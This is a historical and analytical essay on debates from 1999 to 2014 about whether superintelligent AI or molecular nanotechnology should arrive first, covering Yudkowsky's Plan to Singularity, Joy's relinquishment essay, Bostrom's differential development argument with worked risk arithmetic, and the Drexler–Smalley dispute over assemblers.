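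Yudkowsky answered the same day that the chance of building such a colony in time was effectively zero. He thought the most anyone could hope for was a space habitat that used nanotechnology to support itself, and he asked why anyone should help den Otter build a refuge if only den Otter would benefit. A superintelligent Power might be benevolent, he argued, but there was no chance of the goo "deciding not to eat you". He also thought den Otter's preferred future was nearly unreachable. If only one person could ever become a Power, everyone else would try to sabotage that person, and nobody could have more than a one in a hundred chance of winning. He concluded that building an AI as fast as possible gave den Otter a better chance of getting what he wanted, almost regardless of how likely the AI was to be hostile.

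Yudkowsky argued that uploading could not help, because it needed more advanced nanotechnology than a weapon did. In October 1999 he wrote that technology would be able to destroy the planet or build an AI at least five years before it could upload a person. He thought AI needed only a large computer, and by January 2000 he was suggesting Blue Gene, a supercomputer project at IBM.

The reasoning is easier to check as a formula. Let *a* be the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology, *p* the chance that people survive if it does, and *q* the chance that they survive if nanotechnology arrives first. The overall chance of survival is

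*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Making AI arrive sooner increases *a*. This helps only if *p* is greater than *q* and hurrying does not reduce *p* too much. Yudkowsky thought *q* was close to zero, so almost any value of *p* was good enough. Brown objected that *q* was higher than Yudkowsky supposed, and den Otter thought *p* was lower.

Xiaoguang Li, another list member, pressed Yudkowsky on *p* in October 1999. Li summarised the argument for building a superintelligence before nanowar, and Yudkowsky agreed with the summary. But Li thought it more than 99 percent likely that people would matter no more to a superintelligence than virus particles do to people. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know, but would not put the chance of surviving a Singularity below 10 percent or above 60. Three months later, den Otter said they had to assume a 50 percent chance of AI causing human extinction, and Yudkowsky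 replied, "That's good enough for me!"

These are very poor odds, and accepting them voluntarily makes sense only if people cannot avoid building at least one of the technologies. Den Otter wanted delay, which would have been the safest choice if it were possible. Yudkowsky argued in the October message that profit, idealism and general technical progress were all pushing towards both technologies, and that both would keep getting easier until a single person could develop either one, so nobody could suppress them indefinitely. Even if he was right about that, a delay of twenty or fifty years might still have been possible, and people might have used it to find ways to increase both *p* and *q*. Yudkowsky thought they would be more likely to spend the time fighting a war.

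### Choosing between futures

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky announced to the Extropian list that the finished *Plan to Singularity*, a document of about 400 kilobytes, was online (*SITE*, 2000). Its target date for a superintelligence was 2010, if work started soon.

In an appendix, Yudkowsky called the method behind the plan "navigation" to distinguish it from prediction. A navigator estimates how each action would change the probabilities of different futures, and picks the action with the best overall result. In his example, action A1 has a 30 percent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 percent chance of leading to a Singularity, while the chances for action A2 are 20 percent and 45 percent.

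He did not take the example further, but it can be finished by assigning values to the outcomes. If a Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −*x* and everything else is worth 0, then A1 is worth 0.5 − 0.3*x* and A2 is worth 0.45 − 0.2*x*. A2 is better when *x* is greater than 0.5. A navigator should accept a five-point lower chance of a Singularity for a ten-point lower chance of nanowar if nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. Anyone who thinks nanowar means extinction will probably choose A2.

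Yudkowsky believed that the world would eventually reach either superintelligence or extinction, so he would have expected the other futures to end in one of these two states later. They make up 20 percent of the total under A1 and 35 percent under A2. If a fraction *r* of them eventually lead to a Singularity, the total chance of one is 0.5 + 0.2*r* under A1 and 0.45 + 0.35*r* under A2. A2 therefore also gives the better chance of a Singularity if *r* is more than one third.

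Yudkowsky said he never did such arithmetic. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten, and that if small changes in the numbers changed the answer, people should decide by some other method. His first rule was "Don't toast the planet". He applied it to transhumanists who thought uploaded humans would be kinder than an AI. He argued that even if they were right, they should not sabotage work on AI, because a fight between the two groups would delay both kinds of Singularity and make nanowar more likely.

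### Dates at the current rate

To work out which technologies might arrive before the plan could be completed, Yudkowsky estimated an arrival date for each in what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each date assumes that progress continues at its current rate and that none of the other technologies on the list affects it. The date for AI, for instance, assumes that nobody has nanocomputers.

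| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains altered to make them more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People with brains altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

He started from 2015, the date Drexler had given *Wired*, adjusted it for other experts' guesses and developments since 1995, and arrived at a midpoint of 2012. He gave nanotechnology a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. Reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He did not explain where most of the other dates came from.

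AI was forecast to arrive ten years after nanotechnology, so a project could win the race only by bringing AI forward by at least ten years, to 2010. Elsewhere in the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the deadline was starting to look more like 2005, which would be "damned tenuous", so he preferred to finish by then. These were the dates by which he thought someone would have to build a superintelligence, and he did not claim that either was the most likely date for one.

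He expected uploading thirty years after nanotechnology and judged it much harder to speed up. He expected AI sooner than uploading, but five years after adults with altered brains. He chose AI mostly because people could easily invest in it. A programmer needs only a computer, whereas experiments on people's brains are slow and governments might ban them. Children with altered brains would also need decades to grow up.

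A rough calculation, which Yudkowsky did not make himself, illustrates how much the dates matter. Suppose that the arrival dates of nanotechnology and AI are independent and normally distributed. Nanotechnology has a mean of 2012 and a standard deviation of 4.5 years, which fits the ranges he gave, and AI has a mean of 2020 and an assumed standard deviation of 8 years. The gap between them then has a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of √(4.5² + 8²), or about 9.2 years, so the probability that AI comes first is about 19 percent. If the plan moves the mean date for AI to 2010, the probability rises to about 59 percent. The table gives other cases, with the same standard deviation of 8 years for uploading.

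| Technology and mean date | Chance of arriving first if nanotechnology's mean is 2012 | Chance if nanotechnology's mean is 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2020 | 19% | 14% |
| AI, 2010 | 59% | 50% |
| AI, 2005 | 78% | 71% |
| Uploading, 2040 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Uploading, 2030 | 2% | 1% |

Even if someone sped up uploading by ten years, it would almost certainly arrive after nanotechnology. AI would have a reasonable chance of arriving first, though a mean date of 2010 for AI gives only even odds against his revised date for nanotechnology.

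If nobody survives when nanotechnology comes first, moving AI from 2020 to 2010 triples the overall chance of survival, from 0.19*p* to 0.59*p*. This holds for any fixed value of *p*, which helps explain why Yudkowsky seemed so relaxed about its value. With his range of 10 to 60 percent for *p*, the chance of survival rises from 2–11 percent to 6–35 percent. But a team in a hurry may build a more dangerous AI. Speeding up is worthwhile only if people are at least a third as likely to survive the hurried AI as the slower one.

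The assumption that the dates are independent is also doubtful. Faster computers would help both technologies, so the two would tend to arrive early together or late together. With a correlation of 0.5, AI's chance of coming first with a mean date of 2020 falls from 19 to 12 percent. Yudkowsky's plan could also have made the race harder to win. He wanted to give away the basic design of an AI and let an industry grow around it, so that companies would pay for improvements that the final project could use. Drexler had expected automated engineering to bring the first assembler sooner, and an industry full of cheap AI tools might have provided that automation. CRNS dates exclude such effects by definition, so they could not show that speeding up AI might also bring the deadline forward.

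### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought he might well lose the race, and the plan includes a long section on what to do if he did. The first priority would be to keep the human species alive, even if most people, including himself, died, because someone among the survivors would eventually write an AI.

For this he proposed survival stations, probably in space. They would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a new society, and be away from the fighting. They would also have to exist before anyone had military nanotechnology. This would be hard because, as he had told den Otter, a colony could support itself only with nanotechnology. The builders would have to finish between the first assembler and the first weapons, and he had predicted that the weapons would come first. He therefore proposed designing the stations in advance, as Drexler and Merkle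 were doing with machine parts. As a start, he suggested that the institute might pay for a paper on what a station would need.

He thought the most effective idea was a brute-force seed AI. Programmers would write it for nanocomputers that did not yet exist, and it would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He believed it examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov two, so it had won with perhaps a billionth of his intelligence. It was an open question whether a program could reach general human intelligence this way, but he thought the evolution of the human brain gave some reason for hope.

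If it could, the world would be in danger only from the arrival of the first assembler until that of the first nanocomputer, or slightly longer. He thought this period would be short and that a nanocomputer might even have to come first, though the experts in the *Wired* table had disagreed about the gap by as much as a century. The plan was also more optimistic than his message of January 1999, in which he had predicted that a seed AI for such powerful hardware would need months of debugging and that someone would release grey goo in the meantime.

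If no such program was ready, doctors could try to enhance a human brain in an emergency by attaching tiny devices to single neurons to change or extend how they process information. The patient would then write the brute-force AI or find another solution. Yudkowsky acknowledged that machines that work safely inside a living brain are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air. The doctors would therefore have to design everything in advance, rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled the nanotechnology, or take serious risks with the patient.

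He had also come to agree with Brown about nuclear war. The plan accepts that one would probably not wipe out humanity and might set it back ten to fifty years, after which the race would start again. He suggested storing knowledge about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia, so that AI would have a better chance the second time. He also said transhumanists should get to know the people at Zyvex beforehand, since every plan for the period after the first assembler depended on access to one.

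### The case for an institute

In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropian list that reaching the Singularity took time, brains and money, and that singularitarians had less money than time or brains. The plan proposed the Singularity Institute as a way to raise money. Some of his reasons were unrelated to nanotechnology: people get more done when they work full time, the final program would probably have to run on rented supercomputers, and donors would like to deduct their gifts from their taxes.

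The deadline determined how large the institute had to be and how fast it had to work. Yudkowsky expected it to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought an organisation of this size could probably reach the Singularity "given unlimited time", but perhaps not by 2005 or 2010. Because he thought time was probably short, he wanted to win over Silicon Valley, where wealthy supporters might pay for dozens of research projects.

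The first budget was tiny compared with the aim. Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would keep the project going for three years, paying for one programmer to work on Flare, a new programming language, and for himself to work on the first version of the AI. He was very reluctant to found the institute himself and asked readers to suggest someone with more drive and charisma.

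*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which helped start a dispute over his record in 2022, presents fear of nanotechnology as a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. Yudkowsky's plan supports this view, and it is better evidence because he wrote it before the institute existed. On its first pages he wrote that to win, "we need to create an AI", and to avoid losing, "we need to outrace nanotechnology". He would have wanted to build an AI anyway. He had published a design for one in 1998 and was sure that humanity, if it survived, would create a Singularity sooner or later, but he thought the work could not wait because of nanotechnology.

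When the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He now believed that a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had thought, so a private research team could build it in three stages, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. Dropping the industry also removed one way the plan might have sped up nanotechnology. By October the institute's best guess, given on its website, was that its AI would exceed human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. The institute also answered "Yes" there to the question of whether minds built to its own design would be friendly to humanity. A year earlier Yudkowsky had put the chance of surviving a Singularity at 60 percent at most, and in 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken to think superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

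In early 2001 Yudkowsky explained on the Extropian list why his dates had become so much earlier. One reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. Another was that he had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, partly because nerve cells fire only about 200 times a second. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a reduction of that size makes the date 15 to 20 years earlier. His 1996 forecast of 2025 would then become 2005 to 2010, which matches the target in the plan.

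He also gave a non-technical reason. He had previously used the date to joke about whether he would ever collect a pension, but now he used it to schedule things he wanted to do before the Singularity. For that purpose, a date that was too early was safer than one that was too late.

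## Which should come first? The arguments of 2000 to 2014

Yudkowsky made his case for building AI first mostly to other transhumanists. In April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute opened, a much larger audience read about the same dangers in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) shared much of Yudkowsky's fear but wanted people to build neither technology. Others wanted nanotechnology under strict controls, or expected the two technologies to develop together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for superintelligence first, more carefully than anyone had on the Extropian list.

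### Giving up both

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and helped design three families of microprocessors, so he was hardly an enemy of technology. He read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it calming, because with so much progress on the way he felt less need to stay up all night solving problems himself. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon.

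Two conversations changed Joy's mind. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or merge with them. The next summer the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, was now practical. Joy had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but he now expected another thirty years of improvement. Computers in 2030 would then be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which would make an intelligent robot possible. He also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

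Joy's evidence for that last date is thin. Making a molecule that works as a switch is still far from making an arm that puts other molecules in place. He expected molecular electronics to make so much money that investors would fund every other kind of nanotechnology too, but funding is not evidence of how hard the arm is to build. Drexler had made a similar jump in 1993, when he extrapolated from the chip industry.

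Joy's main argument hardly depends on when the technologies arrive. He grouped nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering together because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb blows up only once. He added that a small group, or even one person, might be able to make a destructive replicator with knowledge alone.

Joy considered two ways of living with this danger and rejected both. People could move into space, but most would stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. They could also build Drexler's shield of defensive nanomachines. Yudkowsky had expected the shield to fail, but Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack the body it protects, and he thought nothing could prevent this. He concluded that the only remaining choice was to leave the technology alone, which he called relinquishment.

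His best precedent was biological weapons. The United States stopped developing them without waiting for other countries, because it had realised that they take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy. The same is true of a replicator, since whoever designs the first one does the hard part for everyone else. International conventions against biological weapons and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

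Joy admitted that inspectors would have a harder job than they had with nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, and governments could keep weapons research in a few national laboratories. But companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary products, so inspectors would have to look inside private laboratories and computers on a scale nobody had tried. He proposed better protection for trade secrets, an oath for scientists and more whistleblowers.

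The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. The world survived that, but it might not survive one secret programme to build replicators. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, explained that an imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm. With nanomachines that can copy themselves outdoors, a single violation could destroy humanity. Bostrom also thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential.

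This is a good objection to permanent relinquishment but a weaker one to delay, because a ban that fails after thirty years has still delayed the technology by thirty years. Bostrom agreed that people can influence how fast a technology develops.

### Assemblers under controls

The Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group founded in 2002, wanted engineers to develop molecular manufacturing under controls. This approach would keep the medical and economic benefits that Joy was willing to give up, and it would make careful people more likely to get the technology before careless ones. It also wouldn't require anyone to trust a superintelligence.

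Controls are most convincing as a safeguard against grey goo. Besides using the safer designs that Drexler favoured, engineers could keep assemblers in sealed, tamper-proof laboratories and build them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. Because of such precautions, Bostrom put accidents with nanotechnology only sixth in his rough ranking of sudden disasters that might cause extinction.

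He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war. Safe design does little to stop someone who wants an unsafe machine. He also thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to develop than a reliable defence against it, so controls would have to hold from the time the weapon became possible until the defence did.

Bostrom imagined that this period might begin with a leading laboratory building a general-purpose assembler. Designs for dangerous replicators would already be on the Internet because of design-ahead, and other laboratories would be only a few steps behind because most of the research was public. He would have a coalition of countries restrict the use of assemblers, without banning them, and monitor everyone until defences were ready. The coalition would put pressure on any country that refused to join and, if persuasion failed, use force. He was prepared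 to accept a pre-emptive strike on a sovereign state, perhaps with compensation for its people afterwards.

If the danger is as great as he supposed, it is hard to see how milder controls could work, since one uncontrolled assembler is enough to cause a catastrophe. But a strike might start the war that the controls were meant to prevent. Bostrom repeated an argument, similar to Yudkowsky's, that rivals with nanotechnology would have more reason to strike first than nuclear powers had. Such rivals are unlikely to let foreign inspectors in.

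### Growing up together

Kurzweil put little emphasis on a strict order. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, AI to reach human level in 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045, with advances in each technology contributing to the other.

If he was right, neither technology would be finished while the other was still missing. People would have years of practice with weak versions of both and could build defences with tools about as good as the attackers'. When Joy described Kurzweil's ideas to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

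That is plausible for most products, but replicators may be an exception. A slight improvement might make a harmless machine that can almost copy itself outdoors dangerous. Joy pointed out that the last step in these technologies need not be large or difficult, and recalled how the cloning of a mammal had surprised everyone. Kurzweil did not think gradual change made the world safe either. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", while admitting that people had always accused him of optimism.

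### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom thought people probably could not stop a profitable technology, but could affect how fast it developed and perhaps whether it came before or after another one. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, he argued that vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and that defences against nanotechnology attacks should be in place before many countries or groups can carry them out.

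He thought superintelligence was especially worth speeding up because it would help against many threats at once. It had its own dangers, but he believed people would have to face them sooner or later anyway. An early superintelligence could advise on policy and make nanotechnology develop much faster.

Someone who fears nanotechnology could still have reason to want it developed faster. Bostrom was worried about the gap between the first dangerous replicator and the first adequate defence, and faster development would shorten it. If human engineers would need ten years to get from one to the other, a superintelligence that did all the work a hundred times faster would need about five weeks. It could also finish the defence before telling anyone how to make the weapon, though Bostrom did not mention this.

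Nanotechnology would not help make AI safe, because an assembler can supply faster computers but cannot work out which goals to give an AI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom concluded that if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both nanotechnology and superintelligence, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, they may avoid the danger from nanotechnology. He thought the lowest overall risk would come from building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

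Two other claims in the 2003 paper support this. One is that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. If its main goal were to help people, it would have no reason to replace that goal with one that made it help them less, so programmers would need to get the goal right only once. The other is that the first superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to resist. Bostrom expected it to quickly develop molecular manufacturing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Such a system could plausibly find and stop a hidden assembler.

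The protection therefore comes from the same power that makes a badly designed superintelligence dangerous. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories. A superintelligence too weak to take over the world would be safer, but it might also be too weak to police every laboratory.

Bostrom returned to the question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Preferred order of arrival". The argument about nanotechnology had hardly changed in twelve years, but his list of benefits was longer. A blogger's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes the list. A superintelligence would almost eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and pandemics, and would make fewer mistakes than people do with new technologies.

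### A worked example

The argument is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and nanotechnology's chance of causing one is 20 percent if there is no superintelligence to help prevent it and 2 percent if there is a friendly one.

If AI comes first, people survive both technologies with probability 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686, so the total risk is 31.4 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the probability is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, and the total risk is 44 percent. Developing AI first therefore lowers the total risk by 12.6 percentage points.

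More generally, let *A* be the risk from an AI that arrives first and *A*′ the risk from one that arrives after nanotechnology. Let *N* be the risk from nanotechnology without a superintelligence and *n* the risk with one. AI should come first if

(1 − *A*)(1 − *n*) > (1 − *N*)(1 − *A*′).

If AI is equally dangerous in both orders, *A* and *A*′ are the same and the terms for AI cancel. AI should then come first whenever *n* is smaller than *N*, even if AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. The strength of Bostrom's argument is that people who disagree completely about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the order, as long as they agree that the danger will be the same later.

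| Case | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 2% | 30% | 31.4% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI equally dangerous | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Nanotechnology first, delay makes AI safer | 20% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Nanotechnology first, fast computers make AI more dangerous | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI follows within two years | 4% | 30% | 32.8% |

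The order reverses if the extra time cuts the risk from AI to below about 14 percent, less than half its original level. If AI is more dangerous to begin with, a smaller improvement is enough. If the risk starts at 90 percent, the delay would only have to bring it down to just under 88 percent. So people who think AI will almost certainly be fatal have the least reason to hurry, provided they believe extra time would help at all.

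In the last row, the danger from nanotechnology accumulates over time. A risk of 2 percent a year comes to 20 percent in about 11 years, but to only 4 percent in two. Drexler had predicted that the nanocomputer would arrive two years after the assembler. If a friendly superintelligence followed the assembler as quickly, it would hardly matter which came first.

### Would a delay make AI safer?

To cut the risk from 30 percent to 14 in twenty years, researchers would have to remove about 3.7 percent of the remaining risk each year. To do it in ten, they would have to remove about 7.3 percent a year. Whether they could depends on how many people are working on the problem, and in 2002 hardly anyone was. Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the dung fly than on existential risks. With so few people, a small increase might have made a large difference, but the extra years could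 also have gone unused.

These would not be ordinary years, because assemblers would exist. They might make computers vastly more powerful, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom gave several reasons to think that better hardware makes AI more dangerous. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to that part of the book for an online reading group, lists them:

- AI would arrive sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.
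- Programmers could rely more on brute force and would need less understanding of what they were building.
- There might be far more hardware available than the first AI needed, so it could become superintelligent very quickly and people would have less time to respond.
- Small projects would have a better chance of winning, and they are less likely to care about safety.

The second reason matters most in deciding which technology should come first. Yudkowsky's rescue plan of 2000 relied on a brute-force AI of this kind. But programmers who do not understand how their AI works will find it harder to give it the goals they intend. Nanotechnology could therefore move AI from the second row of the table to the fourth, in which case the delay would have made things worse.

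Fast hardware might have one advantage, which is that a sudden rise to superintelligence makes a singleton more likely. A singleton is a single authority that makes the most important decisions for the whole world, and it could end arms races. Even so, Bostrom concluded that more hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term future, although in 2002 he had listed information technology among the things to pursue "as vigorously as possible". He acknowledged that people who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to want speed, since advanced technology might save some of them from dying of old age.

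Nanotechnology might also help, because it would make uploading much easier. In 2002 Bostrom called this the main possible exception to his preferred order. An uploaded person would start with human values, whereas programmers would have to work out how to put values into an AI. An upload's abilities might also be easier to predict, and its rise to superintelligence might be slower.

By 2014 he had doubts about each of these advantages. People are often not very nice, and a copy good enough to do useful work might still be too crude to preserve a person's values. Nobody knows how an upload would behave after someone modified it. Attempts to copy the brain might also produce "neuromorphic" AI first, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Even if uploading went well, somebody might later build an ordinary AI, and people would then have to survive three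 dangers instead of one or two. If nanotechnology has a risk of 20 percent, uploading 10 percent and the later AI 15 percent, the combined risk is 38.8 percent, which is higher than the risk of building AI first in the example.

The value of delay also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Bostrom distinguished state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a given state, from step risks, which people face once when they make a change. By the time of the book, he thought the state risks of a world without superintelligence were low compared with the step risk of creating it. If nanotechnology adds only 0.2 percent risk a year instead of 2 percent, eleven years add about 2 percent, and the total risk with nanotechnology first is 31.5 percent, almost the same as with AI first. Even a slight improvement in AI safety would then make waiting worthwhile.

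The reading-group guide includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thought waiting might be more dangerous than Bostrom supposed. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation. Something must prevent almost all civilisations from spreading through space, and it may still lie ahead of humanity. The obstacle is probably not a superintelligence that fills the universe with its own projects, because astronomers would see that too. Amodei concluded that people should worry more about whatever might happen before AI.

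Grey goo fits this description, since nobody could see it from another star if it consumed one planet and stopped there. A member of the reading group pointed out that an AI that killed its makers and stayed on their planet would fit too. The barrier may also lie in the past, if life almost never starts. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that we can learn little about humanity's chances from the absence of aliens. The objection is a reason to be less sure that waiting is safe, but it does not show that nanotechnology is the danger.

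### Could anyone control the order?

Advice about which technology should come first is useful only if someone can influence the order. *Differential technological development*, a later introduction to Bostrom's idea, raises the worry that trying to change the order is futile because people will eventually develop every feasible technology. Even if they do, a technology can go undeveloped for a very long time when nobody takes an interest in it. People were apparently flying paper hot-air lanterns before AD 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. Nobody planned that delay, though, and it is much harder to deliberately hold back a technology that companies and armies want.

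Bostrom wrote that "we" could affect the sequence to an extent that depended on who "we" were. A government with a large research budget might speed up one field by years. The Singularity Institute, with its tiny budget, could hope to do so only if it found a much easier way to build an AI than anyone expected. It had no obvious way to slow nanotechnology down. Years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues were still exploring in a preprint when and how anyone could put the strategy of differential technology development into practice.

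The two technologies are also hard to develop separately. Faster computers help both, and AI tools that can design molecular machines might bring the first assembler closer long before any AI could protect people from it. Bostrom's steeper curve for nanotechnology helps only if superintelligence already exists when the curve gets steep.

The same invented numbers also apply to a campaign to speed up AI. Suppose each technology is equally likely to come first. The average risk is then 37.7 percent, halfway between 31.4 and 44. If the campaign raises the chance of AI coming first to 60 percent, the average risk falls to 36.4 percent. But if haste also raises the danger of an AI that arrives first from 30 percent to a little over 32, the benefit disappears. Bostrom wanted both great care and speed, but on these figures a small loss of care cancels a large gain in speed.

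The campaign would reduce risk even less if nanotechnology were far away. Bostrom listed the chance of superintelligence arriving before advanced nanotechnology among the things people would like to know, but gave no estimate. If AI is already 95 percent likely to come first, making it certain would lower the total risk by about 0.6 percentage points. Hurrying would cancel that gain if it raised the danger from AI from 30 percent to 30.7 percent. The case for hurrying therefore depended on assemblers being possible and arriving soon.

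## Could assemblers work? The technical dispute and the experiments

If assemblers cannot work, it makes no difference whether AI comes before them. The best-known person to say that they cannot was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. *Engines of Creation* had first got him interested in nanotechnology, and he had given *Wired* 2000 as his forecast date for an assembler, though he may have meant something simpler than Drexler did. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that people would "never" see Drexler's tiny robots.

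### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley had two main objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Both names had already appeared in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. The first objection was that the fingers would not all fit around the place where the bond had to form. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they could not be much thinner than the atoms they held. The second objection was that an atom reactive enough to bond to the product would also bond to the finger, so the arm could not let go. Garfinkel had raised this second objection in 1990.

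Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News reprinted in December 2003 with three more letters between the two men. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His arm would hold a whole molecule with a reactive group at its free end. The molecule's atoms are already bonded to their neighbours, so nothing has to grip them one at a time. Smalley objected that larger building blocks have more atoms to control and would need even more fingers. Drexler had the better of this argument, because the same bonds hold a larger block together.

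He also had an answer to the sticky fingers problem, and the magazine illustrated it with one of his proposed reactions. The tool ends in a carbon atom attached by a double bond. The arm pushes this atom into a strained pair of carbon atoms on the workpiece, and the atom bonds to them. The arm then twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls, which breaks the other half. The carbon atom stays behind because the twist has weakened its bond to the tool. In general, when the tool pulls away, it has to hold its load more weakly than the workpiece does. In 2003 Drexler could support this particular reaction only with calculations.

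### Does precise chemistry need water?

Drexler had mentioned in passing that enzymes and ribosomes do not need fingers either, and Smalley built his next argument on that. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work in water, and that living things that rely on them cannot make steel, copper, titanium or a crystal of silicon. He concluded that a water-based assembler could never build a laser or a computer memory. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes, and how it would detect damaged ones and correct mistakes. The Foresight Institute presented his remark about enzymes as a concession. That is a generous reading, because he was using it to argue that assemblers would have the same limits as living things.

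Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site would do the job that water does around an enzyme. Keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each arm to carry out about a million steps per second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. He pointed out that chemists already grow diamond and semiconductors from vapour. This is a good reply to Smalley's claim that chemistry without water was a vast area that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley did not respond to it.

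In his last letter Smalley argued that a robot arm cannot steer a reaction. Each atom can move in three directions, so a reaction among 20 atoms has 60 coordinates. An arm that moves and turns a molecule controls only six of them. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction, but not the one the engineer wanted. Drexler had already said that engineers could respond to this by changing the conditions or choosing a different product. Smalley replied that the conditions and products that worked would probably make "a very, very short list".

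Richard Jones, a British physicist who also doubted Drexler's plans, thought Smalley's argument would rule out ordinary chemistry too. In *If biology is so smart*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he pointed out that a chemist with a flask controls none of the 60 coordinates, yet the reactions still work. They work because the molecules do not pass through every possible arrangement. If a map showed the energy of each arrangement as a height, most reactions would follow a valley from the starting materials to the product, with one low pass between them. Holding a molecule against a surface gives it fewer ways to leave the valley.

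This answers the objection to mechanosynthesis in general, but it does not show that there are many useful reactions, and Drexler's letters did not list them. On error correction and broken parts, he referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, which proposed spare parts and computer control. Smalley did not discuss the book's calculations. He concluded from the lack of a working strategy that the idea could not work, but people often lack one for things that later turn out to be possible.

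### Jones's objections

Jones gave better arguments of his own in *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), a Physics World article that explained why a tiny submarine would do badly in the bloodstream. At that size, the fluid's viscosity matters much more than momentum, so the submarine would stop almost as soon as its engine did. Water molecules would constantly knock it about (Brownian motion), and its parts would flex. Surface forces are so strong at this scale that it would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Cells cope because they make use of these conditions. Their molecules find each other through random motion, and their proteins work by changing shape.

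Jones concluded that engineers should copy biology and stop worrying about grey goo, because its designers would have to outdo billions of years of evolution. The argument is strong against grey goo but much weaker against a nanofactory, which would keep out water and stray molecules. It therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who fears nanowar.

In 2005 Jones published *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a list of objections that also apply to a sealed factory. Freitas and Merkle later responded to another of his articles, and he published their replies with his own comments in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*.

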